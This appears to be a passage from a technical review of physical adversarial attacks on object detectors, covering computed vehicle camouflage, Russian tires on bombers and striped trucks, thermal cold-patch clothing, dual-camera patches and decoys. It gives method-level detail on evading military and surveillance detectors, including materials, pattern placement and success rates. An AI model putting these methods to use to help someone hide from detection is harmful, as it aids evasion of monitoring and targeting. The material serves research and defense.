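For the physical test, the group printed the patterns on stickers and put them on a 1:24-scale model Audi. They photographed it from all sides at elevation angles of 30 and 60 degrees, taking about 1,200 images of each pattern. They tested only YOLOv3 on these images.

| Pattern | Strong light | Normal light | Low light | Average AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
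| GCAC | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| RAUCA, extended | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| ACTIVE | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| R-PGA | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

R-PGA left YOLOv3 with 4% of its original AP in simulation and 31% on the toy car. The printed pattern was clearly weaker, though the two tests differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to printing. R-PGA's lead over other methods also shrank. Lou and colleagues report a lead of 6.1 points over the extended RAUCA, which they treat as the best competitor. In their own results, however, the best competitor is ACTIVE, a method from 2023, which R-PGA beats by 4.4 points.

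Lighting affected the results more than most differences between methods did. GCAC nearly matched the best patterns in normal light but had almost no effect in low light, so testing in only one kind of light would have given a misleading ranking.

The camera was 20 to 50 centimetres from the toy, equivalent to 5 to 12 metres from a real car, and even the simulated views went no further than 20 metres. These distances suit the study's main concern, self-driving cars, but the cameras in the aerial field tests were at least 30 metres away. The physical test also used only one detector, so it did not test whether the pattern transfers to others. R-PGA is good evidence that someone who knows a detector can compute a pattern that works from many sides at close range, but weak evidence about an unknown detector on a drone.

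### Transfer, appearance and retraining

Other groups have worked on these limits separately. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) computes a vehicle pattern on several detectors at once so that it transfers better. It also repeatedly removes parts of the pattern during the computation, so that the large side panels get effective colours too. The effect declines as the camera moves to the side, but more gradually than with other methods. *VFACamou* (2026), a study of patterned clothing, still describes camouflage under drone observation as highly challenging because the angle and the light keep changing.

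Computed patterns are also conspicuous. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *CNCA*, restricted the search to images that a generator produces from a written description, such as a style of paint. People in their user studies found the results much more natural, and the attack remained competitive with earlier ones. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) first restyles the vehicle to match part of its surroundings, without using a detector, and then adjusts the result against a known model. A pattern that blends in would help someone who has to deceive both the software and a person checking the video.

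These results don't show how a defender would fare after seeing the paint. *RAUCA* recommends adversarial training with its own camouflage, and *CCA* reported that training on its patterns improved the detectors, but only in simulation. Lou and colleagues tested R-PGA only on detectors that had not trained on it. An attacker who still has access to the model can compute a new pattern after each retraining, while one who paints stripes by eye has to guess again.

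### Tires on bombers

The war in Ukraine provides two cases of vehicles altered without any known computation. Around August 2023, Russia began laying old tires on parked bombers and strike aircraft. A satellite image from 28 August shows a Tu-95MS bomber at the Engels-2 air base with tires on its wings and along the top of its fuselage. In *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, an article for the defense news site TWZ, Newdick (2026) recalls that the site was the first to suggest an explanation, which was that the tires were most likely there to confuse cruise missiles and drones that use image matching.

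A missile that uses image matching compares its camera view with a stored picture of the target. A trained detector has no stored picture of a particular aircraft and relies instead on what it has learned from many examples. Tires could interfere with both, since they change the surface and break up the outline of the wings.

In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, called the tires a classic unclassified example in a discussion of AI models and data. Moore said many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above once there are tires on top of the wings. Newdick treats this as confirmation of the theory. Moore has relevant knowledge, but the quoted remark concerns computer vision in general and includes no figures. Moore did not say in it what Russia intended, or that any weapon had missed because of tires.

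The TNO experiments make the claim plausible. Squares of random colours lowered a detector's AP on aircraft, and the large ones roughly halved it, so covering enough of an aircraft with irrelevant material can weaken detection even if the pattern isn't computed. But tires are dark, round and three-dimensional, and nobody has published a comparable test with them.

### Stripes on trucks

The first images of striped trucks appeared at the end of May 2026. www1.ru's *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026), a Russian news report of 31 May, describes a KamAZ truck with stripes over its cab, body and wheels. A day later, Newdick counted at least two patterns on KamAZ and Ural trucks, one of roughly straight stripes and one of leaf-like swirls. The patterns apparently add white paint, and perhaps some black, to the usual dark green.

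These images show that the paint exists and appeared in more than one version within days, but not how many trucks have it, who ordered it or what happened to the trucks afterwards. The claim that it is meant to defeat drones comes largely from pro-Russian military bloggers, several of whom name the Hornet, a US-made attack drone that Ukraine uses against supply routes far behind the front. Outside experts consider that purpose likely, but Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 article, also quotes one of the Russian bloggers who doubted that the stripes would affect modern algorithms at all.

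Ukrainian officials have said little that anyone could check. On 3 June Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on television that the paint would not prevent strikes in any way. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) reports his statement but gives no count of striped trucks hit or missed. A commander has good reason to say this whether or not it is true. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's platform for defense technology, told Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty that Russia is continuously testing new camouflage and that Ukrainian developers adapt their systems in response. That suggests some retraining, but Brave1 did not say what the developers had changed or how well the changes worked.

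### What the drone's software has to do

How much the stripes could achieve depends on what the software does. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, told France 24 that software came to matter because both sides responded to the spread of drones by investing in jamming their radio links. Jamming pushed developers towards drones that can continue without a link and drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam.

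Accounts differ on how autonomous the Hornet is. A Russian blogger says it uses AI in the last phase of flight. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) describes onboard software that may pick out targets in advance for an operator to confirm or adjust. This way, one person can supervise several drones. Some experts believe the Hornet could find and strike targets by itself, but Brave1 insists that a human always authorises the strike. In July, *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from the University of Texas' Radionavigation Laboratory, still described battlefield drones as flown by remote operators.

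Stripes could help most while software searches the video and people look only at what it flags, which is the arrangement the TNO group described. Newdick also thinks the stripes are meant for this search phase. They would help less once a person has chosen the target. Tracking software then has to find the same object in each new frame, and strong contrasts may even make that easier. When an operator watches the video directly, a striped truck is easier to spot than a green one.

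Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, told France 24 that the stripes would offer very little protection if a drone relied mainly on a thermal camera. Nick Reynolds of the British defense institute RUSI added that the effect depends on how the drone combines its cameras and whether the paint itself reduces the heat signature. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) repeats his remarks.

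### Out of distribution, for a while

Todd Humphreys, who leads the Texas laboratory, told Chapple for *Zebra Trucks* (Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, 2026) that stripes might work because they push the vehicles out of distribution. A detector trained on thousands of green trucks learns what they look like, including details that have nothing to do with being a truck. Euromaidan Press reports that Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy made a similar point. Because Russian vehicles share colours and markings, a model trained on them will come to rely on those as well as on shape.

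Earlier patch experiments give some idea of how large such an effect could be, because their controls were also unfamiliar patterns that nobody had computed. Their effects varied widely. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the Seurat crop had little more effect than a plain grey rectangle, while in the study by Kong and colleagues, random noise on vehicles reduced two detectors' mAP by more than half. Stripes cover more of the vehicle than either pattern but leave its outline and shadow intact. A strong effect on some detectors is therefore plausible, but these results can't be used to predict the effect on the detector in a Hornet.

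Humphreys also expects any particular paint job to be effective only briefly. According to the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), developers would have to retrain the model on thousands of images of vehicles in dazzle paint. The Russian side could then change the pattern, and developers would have to retrain it again.

It is still unclear whether painters or developers need less effort for each round. Moore's remarks on tires suggest that the painter has the advantage. As Newdick summarises them, programmers could spend inordinate amounts of time on the problem and gain very little once a new pattern appeared, while striping a truck takes only some white paint. But developers may not need thousands of photographs of real striped trucks, because, as Newdick notes, they can train models quickly in a digital environment. The renderers that researchers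 use to compute camouflage could also paint virtual trucks with any number of random stripes.

Training on random patterns may also help a detector with patterns it has not trained on. In ARMOR, for example, training with random rectangles raised the scores of cars under a computed patch that was not in the training set. If the same holds for stripes, a detector trained on many kinds of bold paint would rely less on paint, and the next new pattern would be less effective than the first. Humphreys's cycle would then slow down rather than restart with each pattern. No one has published a test of this with trucks.

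### Stripes as a target cue

Retraining could raise performance above its old level. Nothing else on the battlefield looks like a zebra-striped truck, so, as Newdick points out, developers could train a drone to look for the stripes. A striped truck would also count as hostile by default, whereas a green one might belong to either side or to a civilian.

That would turn the paint into a disadvantage, but Marijan warned that a system trained too aggressively on a particular pattern could flag things that resemble it, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle or a design on a building. If the drone is armed, such a false alarm could kill people. A careful developer would therefore also train the detector on striped objects that are not trucks, so that it flags something only when it detects both the stripes and a truck. The Russian side could also drop the stripes as soon as it suspected that drones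 were using them to find trucks, which would leave the developers with a cue that no longer appears.

Marijan also suggests that the stripes could be useful even if they hide few trucks, because in a war of attrition a cheap measure can help by forcing the other side to spend time adapting. By that standard, even a pattern that stopped working after a few weeks might have been worthwhile.

### What naval dazzle shows about measuring the effect

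Nobody has published a measurement of the stripes' effect. The public accounts from June and July 2026 describe new patterns and include a general statement that developers are adapting, but they contain no detection scores, comparison of losses or details of retraining.

A similar question about an older form of this camouflage stayed open for a long time. In 1917 the artist Norman Wilkinson persuaded the Royal Navy to paint ships in bold geometric shapes. A submarine commander had to estimate a ship's speed and direction before firing a torpedo, and Wilkinson meant the paint to throw off that estimate, not to hide the ship.

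Meese and Strong (2025) report in *Blodgett's (1919) “Ship camouflage” 105 years on* that the British navy found no clear evidence that dazzle had ever confused the enemy. The American navy celebrated that only 1% of its painted ships had been sunk, but made no comparison with unpainted ones. Videos of burning striped trucks, or photographs of striped trucks that survived, would also lack that comparison.

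The first quantitative experiment on dazzle camouflage was a student thesis by Leo Blodgett at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1919. Observers looked through a periscope at painted model ships on a belt that imitated the sea, and turned a dial to show where each ship seemed to be heading. Each observer made 96 judgements, covering twelve designs, two headings and four painted skies. Blodgett reported errors of up to about 60 degrees and concluded that dazzle worked.

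The experiment had several faults. Each design appeared on only one type of ship, so the effect of the paint couldn't be separated from that of the ship. The simulated weather varied without a plan, and two of the six observers already knew the designs. The control condition was meant to show how people judge ships without dazzle, but Strong said in a university statement quoted by Gizmodo that Blodgett's description of it was too vague to be useful.

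Meese and Strong reanalysed the data and ran a new control experiment with edited pictures of Blodgett's ships. They found that the paint turned the apparent heading by only about 7 degrees. A much larger error, of 19 to 23 degrees, came from people's tendency to see any ship, whatever its paint, as sailing more nearly along the horizon than it is. The two errors add for some headings and partly cancel for others. With a horizon error of 21 degrees, the total would be 28 degrees when they add and 14 when they partly cancel, so in the second case the paint would have improved the observer's estimate.

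Lovell and colleagues (2024), in *Dazzle camouflage*, ran the first quantitative experiment since Blodgett's, using computer screens, and found the same two effects. The horizon error typically cancelled the benefit of the paint, but people with sailing experience made a smaller horizon error, so the paint misled them more. A test on ordinary volunteers may therefore understate how much dazzle misled submarine commanders. The result also depends on what the experimenter measures. Scott-Samuel, Baddeley and colleagues (2011), in *Dazzle Camouflage Affects Speed Perception*, showed that such patterns can distort the apparent speed of fast-moving objects, an effect Blodgett had not tested.

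The stripes' effect on truck losses would be hard to measure even with honest records from both armies. Suppose drones hit 10% of ordinary trucks in a month, and stripes reduce that to 8%. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level would require following about 3,200 trucks of each kind, on the same roads and at the same time. Measuring the effect on a detector would be much easier. It would take one striped truck, one green truck and a drone that films both from the same heights, as Du and colleagues did with patched and unpatched cars, but no public account mentions such a test.

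## Patterns made of heat: attacks on infrared detectors

The stripes on Russian trucks change how the vehicles look in visible light. A thermal camera records long-wave infrared radiation (about 8 to 14 micrometres), which objects at everyday temperatures give off day and night. Black and white paint can give off almost the same amount, so the stripes may not show up in the thermal image. To create a pattern in that image, an attacker has to make parts of the surface look warmer or colder than the rest.

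Most physical tests of these patterns have been on people standing a few metres from a camera at ground level. Nearly all the results for vehicles seen from the air come from simulations or edited images.

### Emitted and reflected heat

Emissivity, written ε, measures how strongly a surface radiates heat at a given temperature, from 0 to 1. An opaque surface with emissivity ε also reflects a share 1 − ε of the heat that reaches it from its surroundings. The radiation leaving each square metre is therefore

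*M* = ε σ *T*⁴ + (1 − ε) σ *Tₛ*⁴

Here *T* is the temperature of the surface in kelvin, *Tₛ* is the temperature of whatever the surface faces, and σ is a physical constant. A camera that assumes an emissivity of 1 converts this radiation into an apparent temperature:

*Tₐ* = ( ε *T*⁴ + (1 − ε) *Tₛ*⁴ )^(1/4)

The results are approximate because the formula covers all wavelengths and a camera records only a band of them. The table shows how warm a surface at 300 K (27 °C) would look in three settings.

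| Emissivity | Under a clear sky at 250 K | Under cloud at 290 K | Surroundings at 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 298 K | 299 K | 300 K |
| 0.30 | 268 K | 293 K | 300 K |

Under the clear sky, the two surfaces appear 30 degrees apart in the image, although they are equally warm. Under cloud the difference shrinks to about 6 degrees, and it disappears when the surroundings are as warm as the surface. A vehicle's roof faces the sky, while a standing person's clothes mostly face the ground and nearby walls, so results for people don't directly apply to vehicles seen from above. Low emissivity doesn't necessarily hide a vehicle, because a roof that looks like 268 K is a conspicuous dark shape on ground that looks like 298 K.

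Most ordinary paints have an emissivity of about 0.9 or more whatever their colour, so a printed pattern shows up poorly in infrared. Colour still has an indirect effect, because dark areas absorb more sunlight and warm up.

Heat also spreads from a heated spot into the material around it, whereas a printer can change colour from one millimetre to the next. In a time *t*, heat travels roughly √(α*t*), where α describes how readily the material conducts it. In mild steel that is about 3 centimetres in a minute and 8 in ten minutes. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) add in *AdvDyn* that heat lost to the air makes such patterns drift. A pattern of different emissivities keeps its sharp edges because the material underneath can be the same temperature everywhere.

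Thermal cameras also have low resolution and record brightness but not colour. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a camera with 384 by 288 pixels in *Thermal Topology Collapse*. With the field of view assumed earlier for the RAND test, that camera would record 7 pixels per metre from 100 feet, compared with 35 for RAND's video. At that resolution, RAND's 1.2-metre patch would be 8 pixels wide.

Unlike thermal attacks, near-infrared attacks use reflected light just beyond visible red. This light does not affect thermal cameras, but many ordinary camera sensors respond to it unless a filter blocks it. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) projected patterns of this light, invisible to people, onto traffic signs. In these ground-level tests, the patterns made recognition software miss or misread the signs in up to 100% of attempts.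 The attack works only if there is a lamp near the sign and the target camera has no filter. Some carmakers leave the filter out because it weakens night vision. The group also built a detector for such patterns, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of up to 99%.

### From light bulbs to car stickers

The early thermal attacks added heat. In 2021 researchers mounted small light bulbs on a board that a person held. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of thermal attacks, reports that such boards cost about five dollars and lowered a YOLOv3 detector's AP for pedestrians by 34.5% in recorded video at ground level. But the bulbs needed power and anyone could see them. Heating films sewn into clothing were hidden from view but still needed a battery.

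Insulation makes clothing look colder without using power, because it keeps body heat from reaching the outer surface. In 2022 a group at Tsinghua University covered clothing with a pattern like a QR code, made of aerogel, a very light insulating material. The clothing hid people from several angles at ground level, but the aerogel was on the outside and looked odd, and seven people needed 15 days to make the clothing. Other groups used warming and cooling pads and searched for good positions by trial and error, so they didn't need the detector's weights.

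Later designs replaced square blocks with curves, grids and computed outlines. Fine grids blur into grey at a distance. Chen and colleagues compared several older patterns with their own on the same ground-level infrared pictures of pedestrians. Random patches hid 5% of the people, the QR pattern hid 16%, and a patch with a computed outline hid 24%. These are digital results from a competing group, which may not have used each method at its best.

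*Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (2024) extended these attacks from people to vehicles. The researchers built a 3D model of a car from real infrared measurements, computed a pattern of stickers on it, and put aluminium versions on two real Mercedes cars. The stickers hid the cars from a Faster R-CNN detector in 91.49% of cases, at various angles and distances. Under the same conditions, the detector found the car when it had no stickers or randomly shaped ones, so the computed shapes mattered. The study is about driving, not aerial surveillance. The radiation balance also implies that metal stickers work only when the car and its surroundings differ in temperature.

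An attack can also act on the air or on the camera's processing. *AirflowAttack* (2026) simulates the shimmer of hot air to mislead models that interpret infrared images taken from above. The shimmer is digital, and the models are vision-language models rather than detectors. Thermal cameras stretch the contrast of each image to make it readable, and according to *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?*, this can enlarge a small heat source into a blob the size of an object. In tests on pedestrians, attacks that exploit this cut mAP by about 50%.

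### Cold patches on people

Most infrared patterns before 2026 suited one person, pose or image. In March 2026 Hu and colleagues presented a single pattern for everyone. It is a grid of cold cells with slightly curved edges. A program sets which cells are filled and how far each edge bends, using only the detector's confidence scores. It starts with 50 candidate patterns, moves each one towards the best found so far, and repeats that step ten times. Like the satellite patch, the pattern has to lower the average score over many images and random distortions.

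The group made the pattern from cold packs worn in a raincoat and took 232 photographs at ground level. The packs hid the wearer from YOLOv3 in 92.59% of cases overall, including every case at up to 6 metres and 85% of cases at 8.4 metres.

The physical test had no control with cold packs in random positions. In digital tests, the exact arrangement made only a modest difference. The best pattern from a random search succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 62% for the group's search and 52% for warm cells. Much of the effect may therefore come from breaking up the warm shape of the body. The choice of detector mattered more. On the same images, patterns computed for each detector hid 90% of people from Faster R-CNN but only 20% from the transformer DETR.

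*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) includes the missing control. The researchers placed 36 small aerogel squares inside an ordinary-looking coat. They computed the positions on a 3D model of a clothed person with a differentiable renderer, much as others have done for vehicle paint. They then filmed eight volunteers turning around at distances of 3, 5 and 7 metres.

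| Coat | Hidden from YOLOv9, indoors | Hidden from YOLOv9, outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| Squares in random positions | 27% | 23% |
| Squares in computed positions | 80% | 77% |

Here most of the effect came from how the squares were arranged. Hu and colleagues' random search doesn't contradict this, because it kept the best of many random patterns, while Zhu and colleagues used a single unselected one. More insulation didn't help. In simulation, 60 squares did slightly worse than 36, and the group had found earlier that a fully insulated coat had little effect, probably because a uniformly cool figure still has a human outline.

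The coat's success drops quickly beyond 8 metres. Its pattern also fades when the air is warmer than about 30 °C, because the squares come close to body temperature. The attacker needs a steady source of heat under the insulation, which a person provides but most panels of a parked car with a cold engine do not.

The attacker needs to know something about the detector too. In the physical tests, the coat computed using YOLOv9 hid people from YOLOv11 42% of the time and from DINO, a transformer, 19% of the time. A coat computed using three detectors together raised these figures to 63% and 57%.

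Both groups retrained the detector on attacked images. This cut the success rate of Hu and colleagues' pattern from 86% to 28% in digital tests, while Zhu and colleagues' pattern fell only from 86% to 75%. When Hu and colleagues computed a new pattern against the retrained detector, success rose only to 37%. This was an adaptive attack, although it used the same kind of shape and the same search as the first. Zhu and colleagues did not compute a new pattern.

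The mix of training images may explain much of the difference. Hu and colleagues used five attacked images for every clean one, while Zhu and colleagues used one attacked image for every nine clean ones. When Zhu and colleagues tried larger shares of attacked images, the detector's AP on ordinary images fell by more than 10%. Hu and colleagues don't report how well their retrained detector found people without cold packs, so we don't know whether their stronger defense caused a similar drop.

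### A surface with adjustable emissivity

Fixed patterns work better against some backgrounds than others. In October 2026 Chen and colleagues tried to solve this with a panel of 24 elements, each of which changes emissivity with voltage. Their program searches for a pattern that makes the network's internal representation of a person less like that of a person and more like that of the background.

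The group computed one pattern for vegetation and another for city scenes. It tested both on people at ground level, first as fixed patterns made of aluminium foil and insulating tape, then on the adjustable panel. The table shows how often each hid the wearer.

| Pattern | Foil, vegetation | Foil, city | Panel, vegetation | Panel, city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 82% | 53% | – | – |
| For vegetation | 91% | 31% | 82% | 42% |
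| For the city | 69% | 80% | 69% | 56% |

Matching the pattern to the scene matters. With foil, the wrong pattern in the city hid the wearer less than half as often as the right one. The abstract reports success rates of up to 91.55% for "dynamic patches," but the panel never exceeded 82%. The higher figures come from separate foil patterns that someone chose for each scene. Even when showing the right pattern, the panel did no better in vegetation than a single sheet of foil with the general pattern, and only about three points better in the city.

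The panel's weak contrast is one likely reason. For small temperature differences, the radiation balance reduces to

Δ*Tₐ* ≈ Δε · (*T* − *Tₛ*)

The panel can change its emissivity by 0.32. The group measured apparent temperature differences of 2 to 3 degrees, which the formula predicts if the panel was about 6 to 9 degrees warmer than its surroundings. A panel on a roof under a clear sky would show more contrast, but the group didn't test one on a vehicle. The panel also has fewer cells than the foil patterns, which made the attack weaker in simulation.

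The panel doesn't sense the scene, so a person has to pick the pattern; Chen and colleagues list automatic selection as future work. The attacker also needs a power supply and a suitable detector. In digital tests, the pattern hid 81% of people from YOLOv5, the detector the group had used to compute it, but only 24% from YOLOv8. The group mentions overhead angles of 45 and 60 degrees but gives no separate success rate for them.

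### Infrared as a second opinion

A printed patch barely changes the thermal image, so a defender with both visible-light and infrared cameras has a second chance to find the vehicle. RAND made the same argument for combining camera images with radar and radio signals.

*Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, published in September 2026, tested attacks on COMO, a detector that merges visible and infrared images inside one network. The tests used DroneVehicle, a collection of paired visible and infrared images of vehicles taken from drones. A patch without an infrared counterpart hid 32% of the vehicles, and adding a simulated infrared counterpart raised this to 53%. The second sensor therefore made the simpler attack less effective but did not stop it.

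The benefit of the second sensor depends on how the system uses it. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* warns that many systems rely more on the thermal camera when the visible image is dark. So at night an attacker may have to fool only the thermal camera. Against the attacks on contrast processing described above, adding a visible camera reduced the mAP loss only from about 50% to 45%.

Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest using disagreement between the two cameras as a warning sign. Suppose each camera independently misses 10% of ordinary vehicles. The two will then disagree on 18% of them. If one vehicle in a hundred carries a patch that always defeats the visible camera, only about one disagreement in twenty involves a patch, so disagreement is a poor test for patches. But each of those disagreements still points to a real vehicle, so a defender who only wants to find vehicles can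 follow them all up. Doing so produces more false alarms, as with the three sensors in the RAND scenario.

### Fooling both cameras at once

Since 2023, attackers have responded with patterns that affect both the visible and infrared images. UNIAP, a method from that year, searches for the best outline for a single patch, because both cameras can record a shape. The patch must be made of a material that stands out in both images. According to *CDUPatch* (2025), such patches transfer poorly from one scene to another.

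*CDUPatch* instead relies on different colours absorbing different amounts of sunlight. Its program learns how each printed colour tends to look in infrared, then computes the patch's colours for both cameras together. The researchers collected a new set of aerial vehicle images to make the patch work at different heights and angles. The method needs sunlight, or at least a surface still warm from it. It also favours strong contrasts, such as black and white blocks, which people notice easily, as *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* points out.

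*MEC-Patch* (Huang, Nie and colleagues, August 2026) uses a round or oval "dartboard" patch whose segments can each be made of a different material. For example, dark-coated aluminium and dark ceramic can look alike to the eye, but in infrared the aluminium looks cold and the ceramic looks warm. An evolutionary program chooses the patch's position, shape and materials, balancing the strength of the attack against the patch's size and visibility. The table shows the share of vehicles in DroneVehicle's aerial images that each method hid in the group's own digital tests.

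| Method | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random patch | 11% | 9% | 2% | 8% |
| UNIAP | 47% | 42% | 34% | 39% |
| CDUPatch | 70% | 67% | 58% | 63% |
| MEC-Patch | 73% | 78% | 82% | 64% |

Random patches had low success rates, so most of the effect came from the computed patterns. However, the patches could cover up to 30% of the vehicle's bounding box, and a patch covering 10% had too little effect. The attacker also benefits from knowing the detector. A patch computed on YOLOv11 hid vehicles from it 74% of the time, compared with 36% to 41% for patches computed on other models. In a separate simulation with snow, desert and night scenes, success fell to between 54% and 59%.

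The ranking of the older methods is uncertain. In the September study, UNIAP and CDUPatch each hid about 51% of vehicles from YOLOv8 on the same collection of images. The September group computed its patches on COMO and transferred them, whereas Huang and colleagues computed theirs on each detector they attacked. CDUPatch's lead may therefore depend on knowing the detector.

Huang and colleagues did not make a physical patch. Their model includes emitted heat, ε σ *T*⁴, but not reflected heat. They argue that emission dominates whenever the vehicle is warmer than its surroundings. In this model, a change in temperature scales the brightness of the whole pattern by the same factor and preserves its relative contrast, so they expect the patch to work in any weather.

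For shiny materials this is often wrong. In the earlier example of a surface at 300 K with an emissivity of 0.3 under a 250 K sky, slightly more than half of the radiation leaving the surface is reflected. The group lists an emissivity of 0.04 for aluminium foil. At that value, the emission-only formula gives an apparent temperature of 134 K, while the full balance gives 253 K. The real pattern would have much less contrast than the simulated one, and almost none when the surroundings are as warm as the vehicle. Real patches would probably depend on the weather far more than the simulation suggests.

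### Shifting one image against the other

Detectors that merge visible and infrared images usually assume that an object appears in the same place in both. The two cameras never line up perfectly, so some detectors correct for an offset, but they treat it as a shift of the whole image. The September 2026 attack moves only one vehicle in the infrared image.

The program cuts the vehicle out of the infrared image, fills the gap with plausible background and pastes the vehicle back a short distance away. A small network chooses the shift, which is limited to 12, 24 or 48 pixels in each direction depending on the vehicle's size in the image. The visible image gets a patch that resembles rust or dried mud. At the vehicle's visible position, the detector then combines the look of a vehicle with the heat of empty ground.

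COMO's mAP on the drone images fell from 88 to 22. The shift contributed more than the camouflage. The attack succeeded 44% of the time with the rust-like patch alone and 60% with the shift. Also changing the loss function raised this to 64%. Adversarial training was the best of three defenses, but on YOLOv8 it lowered the success rate only from 78% to 52%.

These figures count an attack as successful only if the detector finds the vehicle at neither position. The success rate on YOLOv8 was 94% by the usual measure, which checks only the original position. The stricter 78% is more useful to a defender, because a slightly misplaced box still reveals the vehicle.

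This attack is the hardest to carry out, because no paint or panel can move a vehicle's heat image to one side. The researchers justify the shift by pointing out that two cameras may expose or read out their images at slightly different times. A car moving at 15 metres per second travels half a metre in a thirtieth of a second, or about 17 pixels at 35 pixels per metre, so mismatches of the size they simulated can happen at low altitude. But the driver doesn't control the delay between the cameras or know which shift would work best, and a parked vehicle doesn't move between exposures. An attacker could therefore choose the shift only by altering the images digitally.

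The result still reveals a weakness that could matter without an attacker, because networks that rely on exact alignment between images may have more trouble detecting fast vehicles. Running a separate detector on each image and accepting a detection from either would avoid this problem.

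## Decoys and false alarms

Attackers use patches, paint and cold packs to keep a real object off the operator's screen. They can also fill the screen with objects that are not there. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) calls this a false positive attack and notes that continual false alarms can make a system perform worse.

### Dummies, painted outlines and computed patterns

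An inflatable dummy tank has roughly the height, outline and shadow of a real one, so it can fool both software and a person looking at the image. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) mentions mock airbases and dummy tanks as old ways to mislead aerial reconnaissance. It adds that AI-generated pictures of rocket launchers could mislead an opponent about how many launchers an army has. But such pictures work only on an opponent who relies on images from outside sources, because the opponent's own cameras never capture them.

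A painted outline is cheaper than a dummy, but it is flat. Satellite images from 2023 showed the shape of a bomber painted on the tarmac at Engels-2, the base where Russia had laid tires on real bombers. An aircraft with a tail 12 metres high casts a shadow about 21 metres long when the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon and 7 metres long when it is at 60 degrees. A painted shadow never changes. The top of a real tail also shifts against the ground when the camera moves. In an image taken from 30 degrees off the vertical, the top appears 7 metres from the base of the tail, or 14 pixels at half a metre per pixel. Two images taken from different directions can expose the paint, but a detector that processes one image at a time cannot compare them.

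A computed pattern looks like a printed sheet to a person, but a detector reports an object there. This is the appearing attack. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors* (2018) describes a loss term for it, used with faint digital patches in the background of an image. The program considers only candidate boxes that overlap a patch and touch no real object. In each of these boxes it takes the object class *c*′ that already has the highest score, and changes the patch until

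*s*(*c*′) > *s*

The detector then reports an object where there is none. An attacker who wants it to report a particular object, such as a tank, would have to choose the class in advance, which makes the problem harder.

An appearing attack is in some ways easier than a hiding attack. To hide a truck, a pattern has to lower the score of every candidate box that covers the truck, but a single high-scoring box is enough to create a false one. A decoy also doesn't have to work in every frame. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) makes a similar point about systems that react to radar, seismic or other physical signals, where creating a false signal may be easier than completely suppressing a real one.

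RAND's patches provide the clearest false-alarm figures for an overhead detector, although the team wasn't trying to build decoys. With the patch edited into images, the Humvee detector had a recall of 0.73 and an AP of 0.02. Dividing AP by recall gives a mean precision of about 3% over the range of recall the detector reached, or roughly 35 false boxes for every correct one. The printed patches lost nearly all of this effect when filmed from the drone. A tank-sized dummy doesn't have this problem, because its shape remains recognizable at any distance from which the detector could find a real tank.

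An attacker may also cause false alarms unintentionally. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) studies patches against detectors that work on radar images. It classifies their effects as low-confidence detections, missed objects, and numerous false detections. Someone who used such a patch to hide a vehicle could draw attention to its location.

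Researchers have studied hiding attacks much more than appearing attacks. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) benchmarks 11 defenses against both kinds, but its main comparison covers only hiding attacks and it puts the results for appearing attacks in a supplement.

### Three hundred dummies among a hundred vehicles

Suppose an area contains 100 real vehicles and 300 dummies. A detector reports 90% of the vehicles and 60% of the dummies, which gives 90 true reports and 180 false ones. Only a third of its reports are right. In general, with *V* vehicles, *D* dummies, and shares *v* and *d* of each reported,

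precision = *Vv* / (*Vv* + *Dd*)

The attacker chooses the number of dummies, *D*, so precision measured on test images without dummies can't predict precision in the field. With 600 dummies, the same detector's precision would be 20%.

The table shows what happens when the defender changes the threshold, assuming that the scores of vehicles and dummies follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Vehicles reported | Vehicles missed | Dummies reported | Share of reports that are right |
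|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 3 | 241 | 29% |
| 90 | 10 | 180 | 33% |
| 70 | 30 | 92 | 43% |
| 50 | 50 | 46 | 52% |

Even a defender who accepts missing half of the vehicles still gets a false report for nearly every true one.

Having a person check the reports makes them more accurate but takes time. Suppose an operator rejects 80% of the reported dummies and mistakenly rejects 10% of the reported vehicles. That leaves 81 vehicles and 36 dummies, so 69% of the remaining reports are right. At one minute per report, the check takes four and a half hours, compared with an hour and a half if there were no dummies. An operator who has only an hour and a half and checks the reports in random order gets to about 30 of the 90 vehicles. The other 60 may have driven away before anyone looks at them.

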